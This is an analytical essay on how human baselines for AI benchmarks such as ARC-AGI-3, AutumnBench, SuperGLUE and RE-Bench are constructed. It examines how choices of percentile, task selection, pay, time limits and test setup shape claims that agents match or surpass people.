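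The agent's score was also calculated more strictly. Claude Code played each game in three trials, and its result is the average of its best rounds from the three trials. If those were 40, 60 and 80, the agent would get 60, whereas three students with the same results would contribute 80 to the first row. Using the agent's best trial would have raised its 81.8, perhaps above 84.3. The agent already led the best students on average performance over all rounds, 62.3 to 53.5.

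### Many people and many attempts

The best score in a group tends to rise with the size of the group. If scores follow a bell curve, the best score is on average about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean in a group of three, about 2 in a group of 25 and about 2.5 in a group of 100. A baseline that uses the best score therefore depends partly on how many people the evaluators recruited.

The nearest equivalent for an agent is to count a task as solved if the agent succeeds at least once in many attempts. This is not exactly the same, because different people bring different ideas, while one agent may keep making the same mistake. An agent that always solves one half of the tasks and never the other half still scores 50% after 25 attempts, whereas 25 people who each solve a different random half solve practically every task between them. A panel of different agents would be a closer match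 for a panel of people.

*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses a percentile of human scores instead of the best score. Its benchmark, AutumnBench, has 129 problems set in 43 small grid worlds. A player explores a world freely and then has to complete a task, such as steering part of the grid into a target pattern. The researchers recruited 517 people through Prolific, a website for paid online studies, and collected 20 attempts at each problem. For each problem they took the 80th-percentile score, which roughly the top fifth of attempts reach or beat. People scored 90.2% by this measure, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 39.9%.

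If players pass a pass-or-fail problem in five of 20 attempts, their average score is 25%, but their 80th-percentile score is 100%. The models had one attempt per problem because more would have cost too much. An agent with a 40% chance of passing every such problem would average 40% from single attempts, but about 96% if it had 20 attempts at each and the researchers took the 80th percentile.

Opus 4.6 would gain much less than that if it always solved some problems and never solved others. That is probably closer to the truth, since no model scored above zero in 12 of the 43 worlds. People are very likely ahead on AutumnBench, but by less than the 50 points between the two published scores.

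Warrier and colleagues chose the 80th-percentile score because online participants vary a lot in effort, and they describe it as the score of the average engaged human. The 80th percentile is the midpoint of the top 40%, so that description is accurate only if just the top 40% of participants were engaged. That seems too few, since everyone had already passed attention and comprehension checks.

### What "100% solvable" means

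ARC Prize describes the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 as 100% solvable by humans. It tested 458 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco, paying each about $130 for a 90-minute session and $5 for every game they beat. (The paper *ARC-AGI-3* gives 486 participants.) Participants had one attempt at each game, although they could restart a level. Nobody told them that the study was related to AI.

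About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level. "100% solvable" means that every game met this standard, not that any one person could beat all the games or that most people could beat a typical one. On the 25 public games, people won 145 of 342 plays, or 42%. The rate varied from 10 out of 10 in one game to 2 out of 14 in another. The overall rate is probably lower on the private games that ARC Prize uses for official scores, because the designers made those harder.

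A rule that requires two winners out of ten can produce a figure near 100% even when the individual success rate is modest. If each player had a 42% chance of winning each game, at least two of ten players would win in 96% of games.

The 42% isn't directly comparable with agents' scores either, because it counts a player who completes eight of a game's nine levels as a failure, while the benchmark's efficiency score would give that player up to 80%. In the game that only two of 14 people beat, four others completed eight of the nine levels.

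The abstract of *ARC-AGI-3* compares humans, who can solve 100% of the games, with AI systems, which scored below 1% in March 2026. The human figure is the share of games that at least two people beat, but the AI figure is an average efficiency score. Using different measures made little difference then, because the best model scored 0.5% and any reasonable human average would have been far higher. It matters more when agents and people have similar scores, as they do on Learn2Play Bench.

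### From the second-best player to the median

For its efficiency score, ARC Prize originally compared the number of actions an agent took on each level with that of the second-best human player, but found that this could reward luck. In at least one level, players had to make an early choice without enough information, and the wrong choice ruled out the shortest solution. If the second-best player had guessed right, an agent that reasoned perfectly but guessed wrong would lose points. ARC Prize therefore switched to the median player, whose result depends less on one lucky run.

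The median is also less affected than the second-best result by differences in the number of players. One public game had 54 plays and the others had 10 to 15, so the second-best result would have been an unusually strict standard for that game.

The median covers only people who completed the level. Suppose ten people try a level and four finish it, in 20, 30, 40 and 60 actions. The old reference, the second-best result, is 30. The new reference, the median, is 40, because ARC Prize uses the upper of the two middle results when the number of finishers is even. An agent that takes 40 actions would score 56% against the old reference and 100% against the new one. It would also have done at least as well as eight of the ten people, including the six who never finished. momom2 criticises ARC Prize for taking the reference from successful players without analysing how the average person scores.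 METR likewise leaves out failed human attempts when it calculates task lengths.

The change had no effect on some of the hardest levels, because when only two or three people finish a level, the second-best player is also the upper median. This happened on the final level of five of the 25 public games, and final levels carry the most weight. The new reference and a higher cap on level scores together raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

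### ARC-AGI-2's disputed 100%

ARC-AGI-2, the previous benchmark in the series, consists of puzzles in which the player works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. In *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) tested 407 people on candidate puzzles. The public leaderboard lists a human score of 100%.

The forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* calls the 100% human score for ARC-AGI-2 misleading. The score means that at least two people solved at least part of every task within two tries. The post's author doesn't know of anyone who has scored 100% on the whole set. For the older ARC-AGI-1, the leaderboard's human score is 98%, which one person achieved by attempting all 100 private tasks. Someone comparing the two figures could conclude that ARC-AGI-2 is slightly easier for people, although its designers made it harder.

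The post's own estimate of average human performance is 53% or lower. A chart in the paper implies that an average of about 4.8 people solved each of the 120 tasks in the set used to score AI on the leaderboard. ARC Prize had said that about nine or ten people tried each task, which gives a success rate of 53% with nine people or 48% with ten.

Other human averages have been published. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, another forum post, gives 60% for typical people, and Chollet and colleagues report three different success rates. The table shows how some of these figures would change the ratio for GPT-5.2, a since-superseded OpenAI model that scored 52.9%.

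| Human figure | What it measures | GPT-5.2's ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Tasks that at least two people solved at least in part | 0.53 |
| 75% | Success rate of human attempts, aggregated by task | 0.71 |
| 66% | Share of attempts that succeeded, apparently after the final selection of tasks | 0.80 |
| 62% | Share of attempts that succeeded, including many puzzles not used in the end | 0.85 |
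| 53% | The post's estimate for the tasks used to score AI systems | 1.00 |

The last row is the best comparison for GPT-5.2 because it describes ordinary people on the same set of tasks. According to the post, the 75% is probably so high because it includes many easy training tasks. But the 53% is accurate only if the assumed number of testers per task is right. According to the January 2026 version of the paper, between two and ten people attempted each task. If the average for this set was eight, 4.8 solvers would mean a success rate of 60%. ARC Prize has since published the human data, so researchers can now calculate the exact figure.

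The post also gives two possible reasons why people failed so often. Many tasks may have been ambiguous, with several equally good answers of which the grader accepted only one. Even a perfect solver would then fail about half the time. The other explanation, which the post describes as more likely, is that the tasks were simply tricky. Google's Gemini Deep Think later scored 85%, so ambiguity can't explain most of the human failures.

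### Dropping the tasks that people failed

Both ARC benchmarks leave out tasks that fewer than two people solved. This is reasonable, since a task that nearly everyone fails may be faulty. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how developers studied where players got stuck, then revised the game and tested it again. But removing failed tasks also raises the human average, which may account for the difference between 62% and 66% on ARC-AGI-2.

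When the same attempts are used both to select tasks and to measure the human baseline, the baseline tends to make the tasks look easier than they are. Suppose a benchmark keeps a game only if at least two of ten people beat it, and only 10% of all people can beat a particular game. There is a 26% chance that the game is kept. When it is, an average of 2.3 of the ten people have beaten it, so its success rate appears to be 23%. Evaluators can avoid this error by selecting tasks with one group of people and measuring the baseline with another.

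Dropping tasks can also lower an agent's human-relative ratio. At the expenses firm, office workers scored 60% on 100 complex tasks and the agent scored 48%, a ratio of 0.80. If the firm removes 20 tasks that no worker solved, the workers' score rises to 75% on the remaining 80.

- If the agent also failed all 20, it now scores 60%, and the ratio is still 0.80.
- If the agent solved eight of the 20, it now scores 50%, and the ratio falls to 0.67.

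In the second case, the firm has discarded some of the agent's successes but none of the workers'. A benchmark built this way can't show that agents can do things people can't.

### Sample size and recruitment

A study can have many participants and still measure each task imprecisely. ARC Prize tested over 450 people, but only about ten per game. If four out of ten people win a game, that game's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%. The overall figure of 42% is more precise, with an interval of about 37% to 48% if the plays were independent. Each person played several games, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger.

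Participants' backgrounds may not matter much for abstract puzzles. Chollet and colleagues asked participants about their occupation and their experience with technology, mathematics and puzzle solving, and found that none of these was clearly related to their results. We can't assume the same for office software, where knowing the program helps.

Training can also affect scores. Human participants in AutumnBench went through an interactive tutorial, while the models received a written description. To check whether this was unfair, Warrier and colleagues gave three models worked examples from the tutorial and tested them on part of the benchmark. One improved slightly, one stayed the same and one did worse, so the tutorial probably doesn't explain the gap between humans and models.

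### Pay and effort

ARC-AGI-3's participants had 20 minutes for each game before staff asked them to finish. The median failed attempt lasted 5.9 minutes, compared with 8.1 minutes for successful attempts. Many people therefore seem to have given up early.

The pay may have encouraged this. A win earned the same $5 bonus whether the game was easy or hard, so the best way to earn more was to abandon a hard game and look for an easier one. In an average session of about nine games, someone who won 42% would earn roughly $19 in bonuses on top of the $130. The post on ARC-AGI-2 makes the same objection to that benchmark's human study, which also paid $5 per task in 90-minute sessions.

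*ARC-AGI-3* reports that a few participants rushed through the games in this way. It attributes this to a misunderstanding of the incentives and excludes their sessions, though they may have understood the incentives well. The exclusion probably raised the human success rate, because these sessions contained many abandoned games. The study also counted an attempt only after more than 30 actions, so a player who left a game sooner did not add a failure to the results.

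Li and colleagues paid students extra for the highest scores, but effort may still have declined. In one game, players test an unfamiliar machine to learn how to predict its output. The two students with the best results ran 40 and 17 tests in the first round and none in the fifth. Li and colleagues caution that the drop could reflect confidence or frustration as well as lack of effort. The students also weren't allowed to write code, while successful agents used programs to work out the machine's rules. The students' scores therefore don't show how well people can do this work with normal tools.

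### "Superhuman" scores in language tests

Similar problems arose before today's agents. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examined claims that language models had overtaken people on SuperGLUE, a set of ten language-understanding tasks. Models scored higher than people on six of them.

The models took the full tests, but on nearly every task people answered only a sample of the questions. For one task, the sample was 100 questions, or 3% of the test. Where pay was known, it ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour, and Declerck and colleagues suggest that low pay may have reduced human scores. On six tasks, the benchmark's makers tested only workers who had scored at or above the median in a training round.

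SuperGLUE's human scores also mixed individuals with groups. On most tasks, several people answered each question and the majority answer counted. But on a task about word meanings, the human score of 80.0% was an average of individual scores. If five people each have an 80% chance of being right and make their mistakes independently, their majority answer is right 94% of the time. The best of the leading models scored 77.7% on that task, so it was close to an average person but might have been far behind the majority answer of five people.

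### Reporting standards and cost

In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 published human baselines using a checklist they drew up from research on measurement and AI evaluation. They concluded that current methods are neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to measure differences between people and AI reliably, although developers often claim "super-human" performance. Researchers can also use the checklist to plan and report new studies.

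Under STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, evaluators should explain how the human test differed from the AI test. This would cover cases like AutumnBench, which compares the 80th percentile of human scores with single attempts by models. But STREAM covers only reporting, so evaluators could fully describe an unfair comparison and still meet the standard. Developers don't yet report everything it calls for. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three reports on leading models from spring 2025 with the standard and found noticeable differences. It suggests that developers could improve their reports fairly easily by copying one another's best practices.

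More rigorous baselines aren't prohibitively expensive when the participants are members of the public, though cost is a stronger objection when they are experts. ARC-AGI-3's 486 participants would have received about $63,000 at $130 each, plus bonuses. ARC Prize says running a leading model on the full benchmark costs tens of thousands of dollars, so the human payments equal the cost of a few such runs at most, and the baseline can be reused for every later model.

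Experts cost more to test. METR's estimate of $2,500 for 16 hours of skilled work comes to about $156 an hour. At that rate, having three experts attempt each of 30 eight-hour tasks would cost about $112,000, and month-long tasks would cost around 20 times as much.

McCaslin and colleagues allow a report to omit a human baseline, but they want it to explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible and to offer another point of comparison.

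Evaluators who have already tested people can improve their reports with little extra work by publishing the average, median and best results together, along with the number of people each is based on. Releasing the individual results is better still. For example, anyone can calculate the 42% success rate on the public games from the table of plays and wins that ARC Prize published, even though its announcement doesn't state that rate.

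## What it shows when an agent matches or passes the human score

When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.5% on its puzzle games. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard test setup and 99.9% in a second one. High scores like these are as hard to interpret as low ones, for many of the same reasons.

### Two test setups

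The two setups differ in what information a model retains. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a model in the standard setup carries forward only the notes it saves. The second setup, the "provider adapter", also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the record when it gets long.

This difference had caused a dispute in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, called that score terribly low for games that ordinary people can beat fairly easily. OpenAI responded by running the model with its reasoning retained. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with the new settings.

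The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives OpenAI's overall score as 38.3%. That is nearly five times 7.8%, but OpenAI's title refers to a tripling, so the two scores probably cover different sets of games. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted general-purpose settings open to every customer, as long as testers report the settings and the cost. He ruled out software built specially for the benchmark.

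The table shows how much the setup matters. The scores for the last three models in the standard setup come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Month | Standard setup | Reasoning retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's test) |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
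| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's results page lists 97.7% for Fable 5.2 but doesn't name the setup, which was presumably the adapter. Fable 5.2 is 11 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra in one column and slightly behind in the other.

Comparing scores across the columns exaggerates progress. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Within the same setup, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement for two months.

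### What a score of 100% means

In April, ARC Prize said a score of 100% means that an agent completed every level at least as efficiently as the median human. The scoring rules are slightly more lenient, because an agent can earn up to 115% on one level, which can make up for a lower score on another. In a game with six levels, an agent that earns 115% on the first five can take about 26% more actions than the median player on the sixth and still score 100%.

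Astra used fewer actions than the median player on 96% of levels in its run at maximum reasoning effort, which scored 98.6%, not in the 99.9% run. It used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. Without the cap, a level completed with that reduction would score about 429%, so the benchmark score leaves out most of Astra's lead.

The median player is also a fairly demanding standard, since the median covers only people who completed the level. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, whom OpenAI quotes, describes the result as "effectively reaching human parity", which understates it if the comparison is with everyone who took part. People failed to finish 58% of their plays of the public games, and an unfinished public game can earn at most about 82%, which contradicts Alberto's statement that humans reliably score above 90%.

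The result is good evidence that a model can learn an unfamiliar game without instructions, and in fewer actions than most people who complete it. The official test used private games, so Astra is unlikely to have memorised them.

ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. It notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals and are not open-ended like the real world. It also said at launch that a top score would not prove AGI.

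In April, however, ARC Prize had cited the gap between people and AI on these games as evidence that AGI had not arrived. The two positions are consistent if being able to learn the games is necessary for AGI but not sufficient. But a low score is evidence that a model falls short of AGI only if it comes from a lack of ability, and some of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures came from the setup.

### Why action efficiency stopped separating people from AI

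ARC Prize had expected the number of actions to keep distinguishing AI systems from people, because a system that could finish a game might still need far more exploration than a person. ARC Prize says systems that try moves by brute force still need that much more exploration. But leading models tend either to miss how a game works or to understand it and then play about as efficiently as people do.

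One likely reason is that the score doesn't count thinking. *ARC-AGI-3* combines time, computation, data and risk into a single count of actions. A person can press a key in half a second to see what it does, so they have little reason to work that out beforehand. Suppose one of five keys rotates a block. A player who tries them in turn might need five actions, while an agent that deduces the right key from earlier screens needs one.

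Astra's costs fit this explanation. With the adapter, its run at maximum reasoning effort cost less ($17,332) than its run with reasoning effort set to "none" ($23,457), presumably because it needed fewer moves when it reasoned more about each one. Astra also wrote down the rules of each game in a compact algebraic shorthand and used it to plan whole sequences of moves.

The human baseline is also well above the minimum number of actions needed, because it includes the actions people took to find out how a game works. ARC Prize therefore separately estimates the fewest actions that someone who already knows the rules would need.

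### What equal conditions would be

ARC Prize gave people and models the same information about the games. Giving them equal conditions in other respects is harder.

Memory is the clearest example. In the standard setup, a model has to write notes after every move and then loses everything else. ARC Prize defends this setup because it is the same for every company's model, and because it believes a future AGI should be able to cope with it. That uniformity makes the setup suitable for comparing models. People kept their memories throughout a game, so the adapter is closer to the conditions they had, although they had no scratch pad and a model can keep exact written notes.

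Tools can widen the difference. In a third setup, called PRO-LONG, Astra could write and run code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the people it tested could not run code. For an employer, a comparison that includes tools might be fairer, as long as the employees have them too.

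People had a time limit for each game, while models have a limit on how many actions they can take. A careful but slow person could therefore run out of time in a game that an equally careful model would finish.

People also had only one attempt at each game, whereas ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort in each setup. The widely quoted scores are the best of the six. Quoting the best score makes little difference with the adapter, where the lowest was 96.7%, but in the standard setup the scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% and averaged 45%.

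People were clearly cheaper than Astra. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game. Participants received about $12.78 per attempted game, plus $5 for each win. If they won 42% of the time, as on the public games, each win would have cost about $35. They probably won less often on the harder private games, which would raise their cost per win, so Astra may have cost somewhat less than ten times as much per win.

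ARC Prize also estimates that the electricity equivalent of a participant's brain activity would cost 0.067 cents per game. This figure is of little use for comparing costs, because the price of running Astra also has to cover chips, buildings and staff.

### How the time limit can decide the winner

RE-Bench, which METR published in 2024, shows that changing the time allowed can reverse a result. It has seven open-ended tasks in AI research engineering, such as making a program run faster. METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts and compared them with agents that had the same total time. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the best agents, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent.

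The factor of four partly reflects how little the experts had achieved after two hours. The agents' best result could not get worse with more time, and the experts had still overtaken it by the eight-hour mark, so the experts' score at two hours must have been less than a quarter of their score at eight. People need time to understand the starting code, while an agent can read it and try several ideas within minutes.

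Agents have since become much better at longer research tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often coding agents succeed on the company's own research work:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Longer tasks as a share of shorter ones | 57% | 76% |

Agents still do worse on the longer tasks, but the relative difference has shrunk. These figures don't show whether experts now need more than eight hours to overtake agents, because OpenAI gives no success rate for people. The tasks also differ from RE-Bench's, where a partial improvement earns a partial score. METR's expenditure horizon, which compares agents and people by budget, comes closer to repeating the original comparison.

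### A lead that grows on harder cases

An agent's lead can also grow as tasks get harder. In a study that Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026, its diagnosis system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. The cases included typical emergency cases and very hard ones from the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

| | Typical emergency cases | Very hard cases |
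|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's system | 80% | 83% |
| Generalist physicians | 47% | 36% |
| Human-relative ratio | 1.70 | 2.31 |
| Gap in percentage points | 33 | 47 |
| Gap in log-odds | 1.51 | 2.16 |

The gap widens on any scale, because the system scored slightly higher on the very hard cases and the physicians scored lower. These cases were evidently harder only for the generalists. A rare disease is difficult for a doctor who has never seen it, but a language model may have read about it many times.

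The conditions the physicians worked under had a large effect on the results of an earlier version of the study. King and Nori (2025), in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, reported that the system correctly diagnosed up to 85% of the journal's cases, more than four times the physicians' rate. The 21 physicians worked without search engines, textbooks or colleagues and scored 19.9%, according to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that these are core resources of modern medicine and that 21 generalists were too few to support broad conclusions.

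The physicians in the 2026 study had reference materials and scored 36%. The system kept a large lead, but the ratio of its score to theirs fell from about 4.3 to 2.3. The materials may not explain the whole drop, since other details of the study could also have changed.

Generalists are the right comparison if a hospital would use the system to advise doctors at a patient's first visit, because a generalist is often the first to see a puzzling illness. To support a claim that AI diagnoses the hardest cases better than doctors do, the comparison should also include the specialists who would eventually take over such cases. These specialists should come from several fields, because a heart specialist may do no better than a generalist on a rare skin disease.

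A fairer test would let generalists refer patients to specialists. Suppose they choose the right specialist for 75% of the very hard cases, the specialist solves 80% of those, and the generalists solve 36% of the rest. Together they would solve 69%, and the system's ratio would be 1.20. If referrals made no difference to the typical cases, the ratio there would stay at 1.70, so the system's lead would shrink on harder cases. The specialists' figures are invented, but they show that whether the lead grows or shrinks with difficulty could depend on which doctors Microsoft tested.

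### Performance and competence

The psychologist Chaz Firestone discussed this kind of problem in a 2020 article, *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*. Competence is what a person or machine can do, and performance is what they do in a particular test. Someone fluent in a language may still make grammatical mistakes when tired.

Firestone was mainly concerned that researchers conclude a machine lacks an ability when it fails an unfair test. Adversarial images, for example, are altered to make image-recognition software misidentify objects. People who are asked to guess which label the machine chose do better than chance, so these errors may not show that machines see very differently from people. Firestone recommended giving people and machines similar constraints before drawing conclusions about their abilities.

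GPT-5.6 Sol's failures in July illustrate Firestone's concern. The model performed badly because the setup discarded its reasoning, and it completed the same game once the setup let it keep that reasoning. The same caution applies to human scores, since the physicians who scored 19.9% without reference books might have known how to find many of the diagnoses they missed.

A pass shows that an agent had some way of getting the right result in that test, but it doesn't show how broad the agent's ability is. In an early experiment by ARC Prize, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% by itself on a variant of one game and 97.1% with software from a team at Duke University. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the software. Much of the success on the first game evidently came from strategies that the software's designers had supplied, and these didn't help with the other game.

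Training can have a similar effect that is harder to see. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, nearly four times the previous record in the standard setup. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that the model improved far less over its predecessor on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private test of similar puzzle games. It stated the hidden rules of a game built from common mechanics before its first move, but it scored below the older model on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of this type, though the test can't show what Anthropic used in training.

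ARC Prize attributed the same jump to better logical reasoning. Both explanations could be partly right, and the ARC-AGI-3 score alone can't separate them. Matched pairs like those of Yin and colleagues would help. If unfamiliar changes to the games lowered the model's score but not the human score, the model's success would have depended on something narrower than the general ability to learn new games.

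### From a benchmark to a job

An agent can have real ability and match the human score on a benchmark, yet still not match people at a job. Astra, for example, scored eight times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard setup, but The Next Web reports that the two models tied at 61 on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Astra improved on long knowledge-work tasks but got worse on banking support and on a set of tasks weighted by economic value.

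Jobs also combine tasks that agents do well with tasks they do badly. At OpenAI, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those involving writing code for the systems that run finished models. Similarly, Claude Opus 4.8 passed the human score on OSWorld yet completed only about a fifth of OSWorld 2.0's longer workflows.

A few tasks that an agent can't do may outweigh its advantage on the rest. Suppose office workers process 90% of expense claims correctly, and an agent processes 95% of those with complete paperwork correctly. One claim in five lacks a receipt and requires a phone call to the employee, which the agent can't make. The agent correctly processes only 76% of all claims, although it would outscore the workers on a benchmark limited to claims with complete paperwork.

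Agents taking a benchmark usually don't have to decide what needs doing. In ARC-AGI-3 the player has to discover the goal, but the goal is fixed and the game signals when the player reaches it. An employee often has to work out what a manager wants from a vague request, and may not find out for weeks whether the guess was right. thezvi, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty judging what users want. This is one commentator's assessment, but even a perfect ARC-AGI-3 score doesn't measure that ability.

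Tests on real work reduce some of these problems. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes a study by researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center that included real emergency patients. An OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors at diagnosis and care decisions. From one patient's records, it correctly flagged a history of lupus, an autoimmune disease, as the likely cause of the symptoms. This task is much closer to a doctor's work than a puzzle game is, but the model still relied on records that hospital staff had made by questioning and examining the patient.
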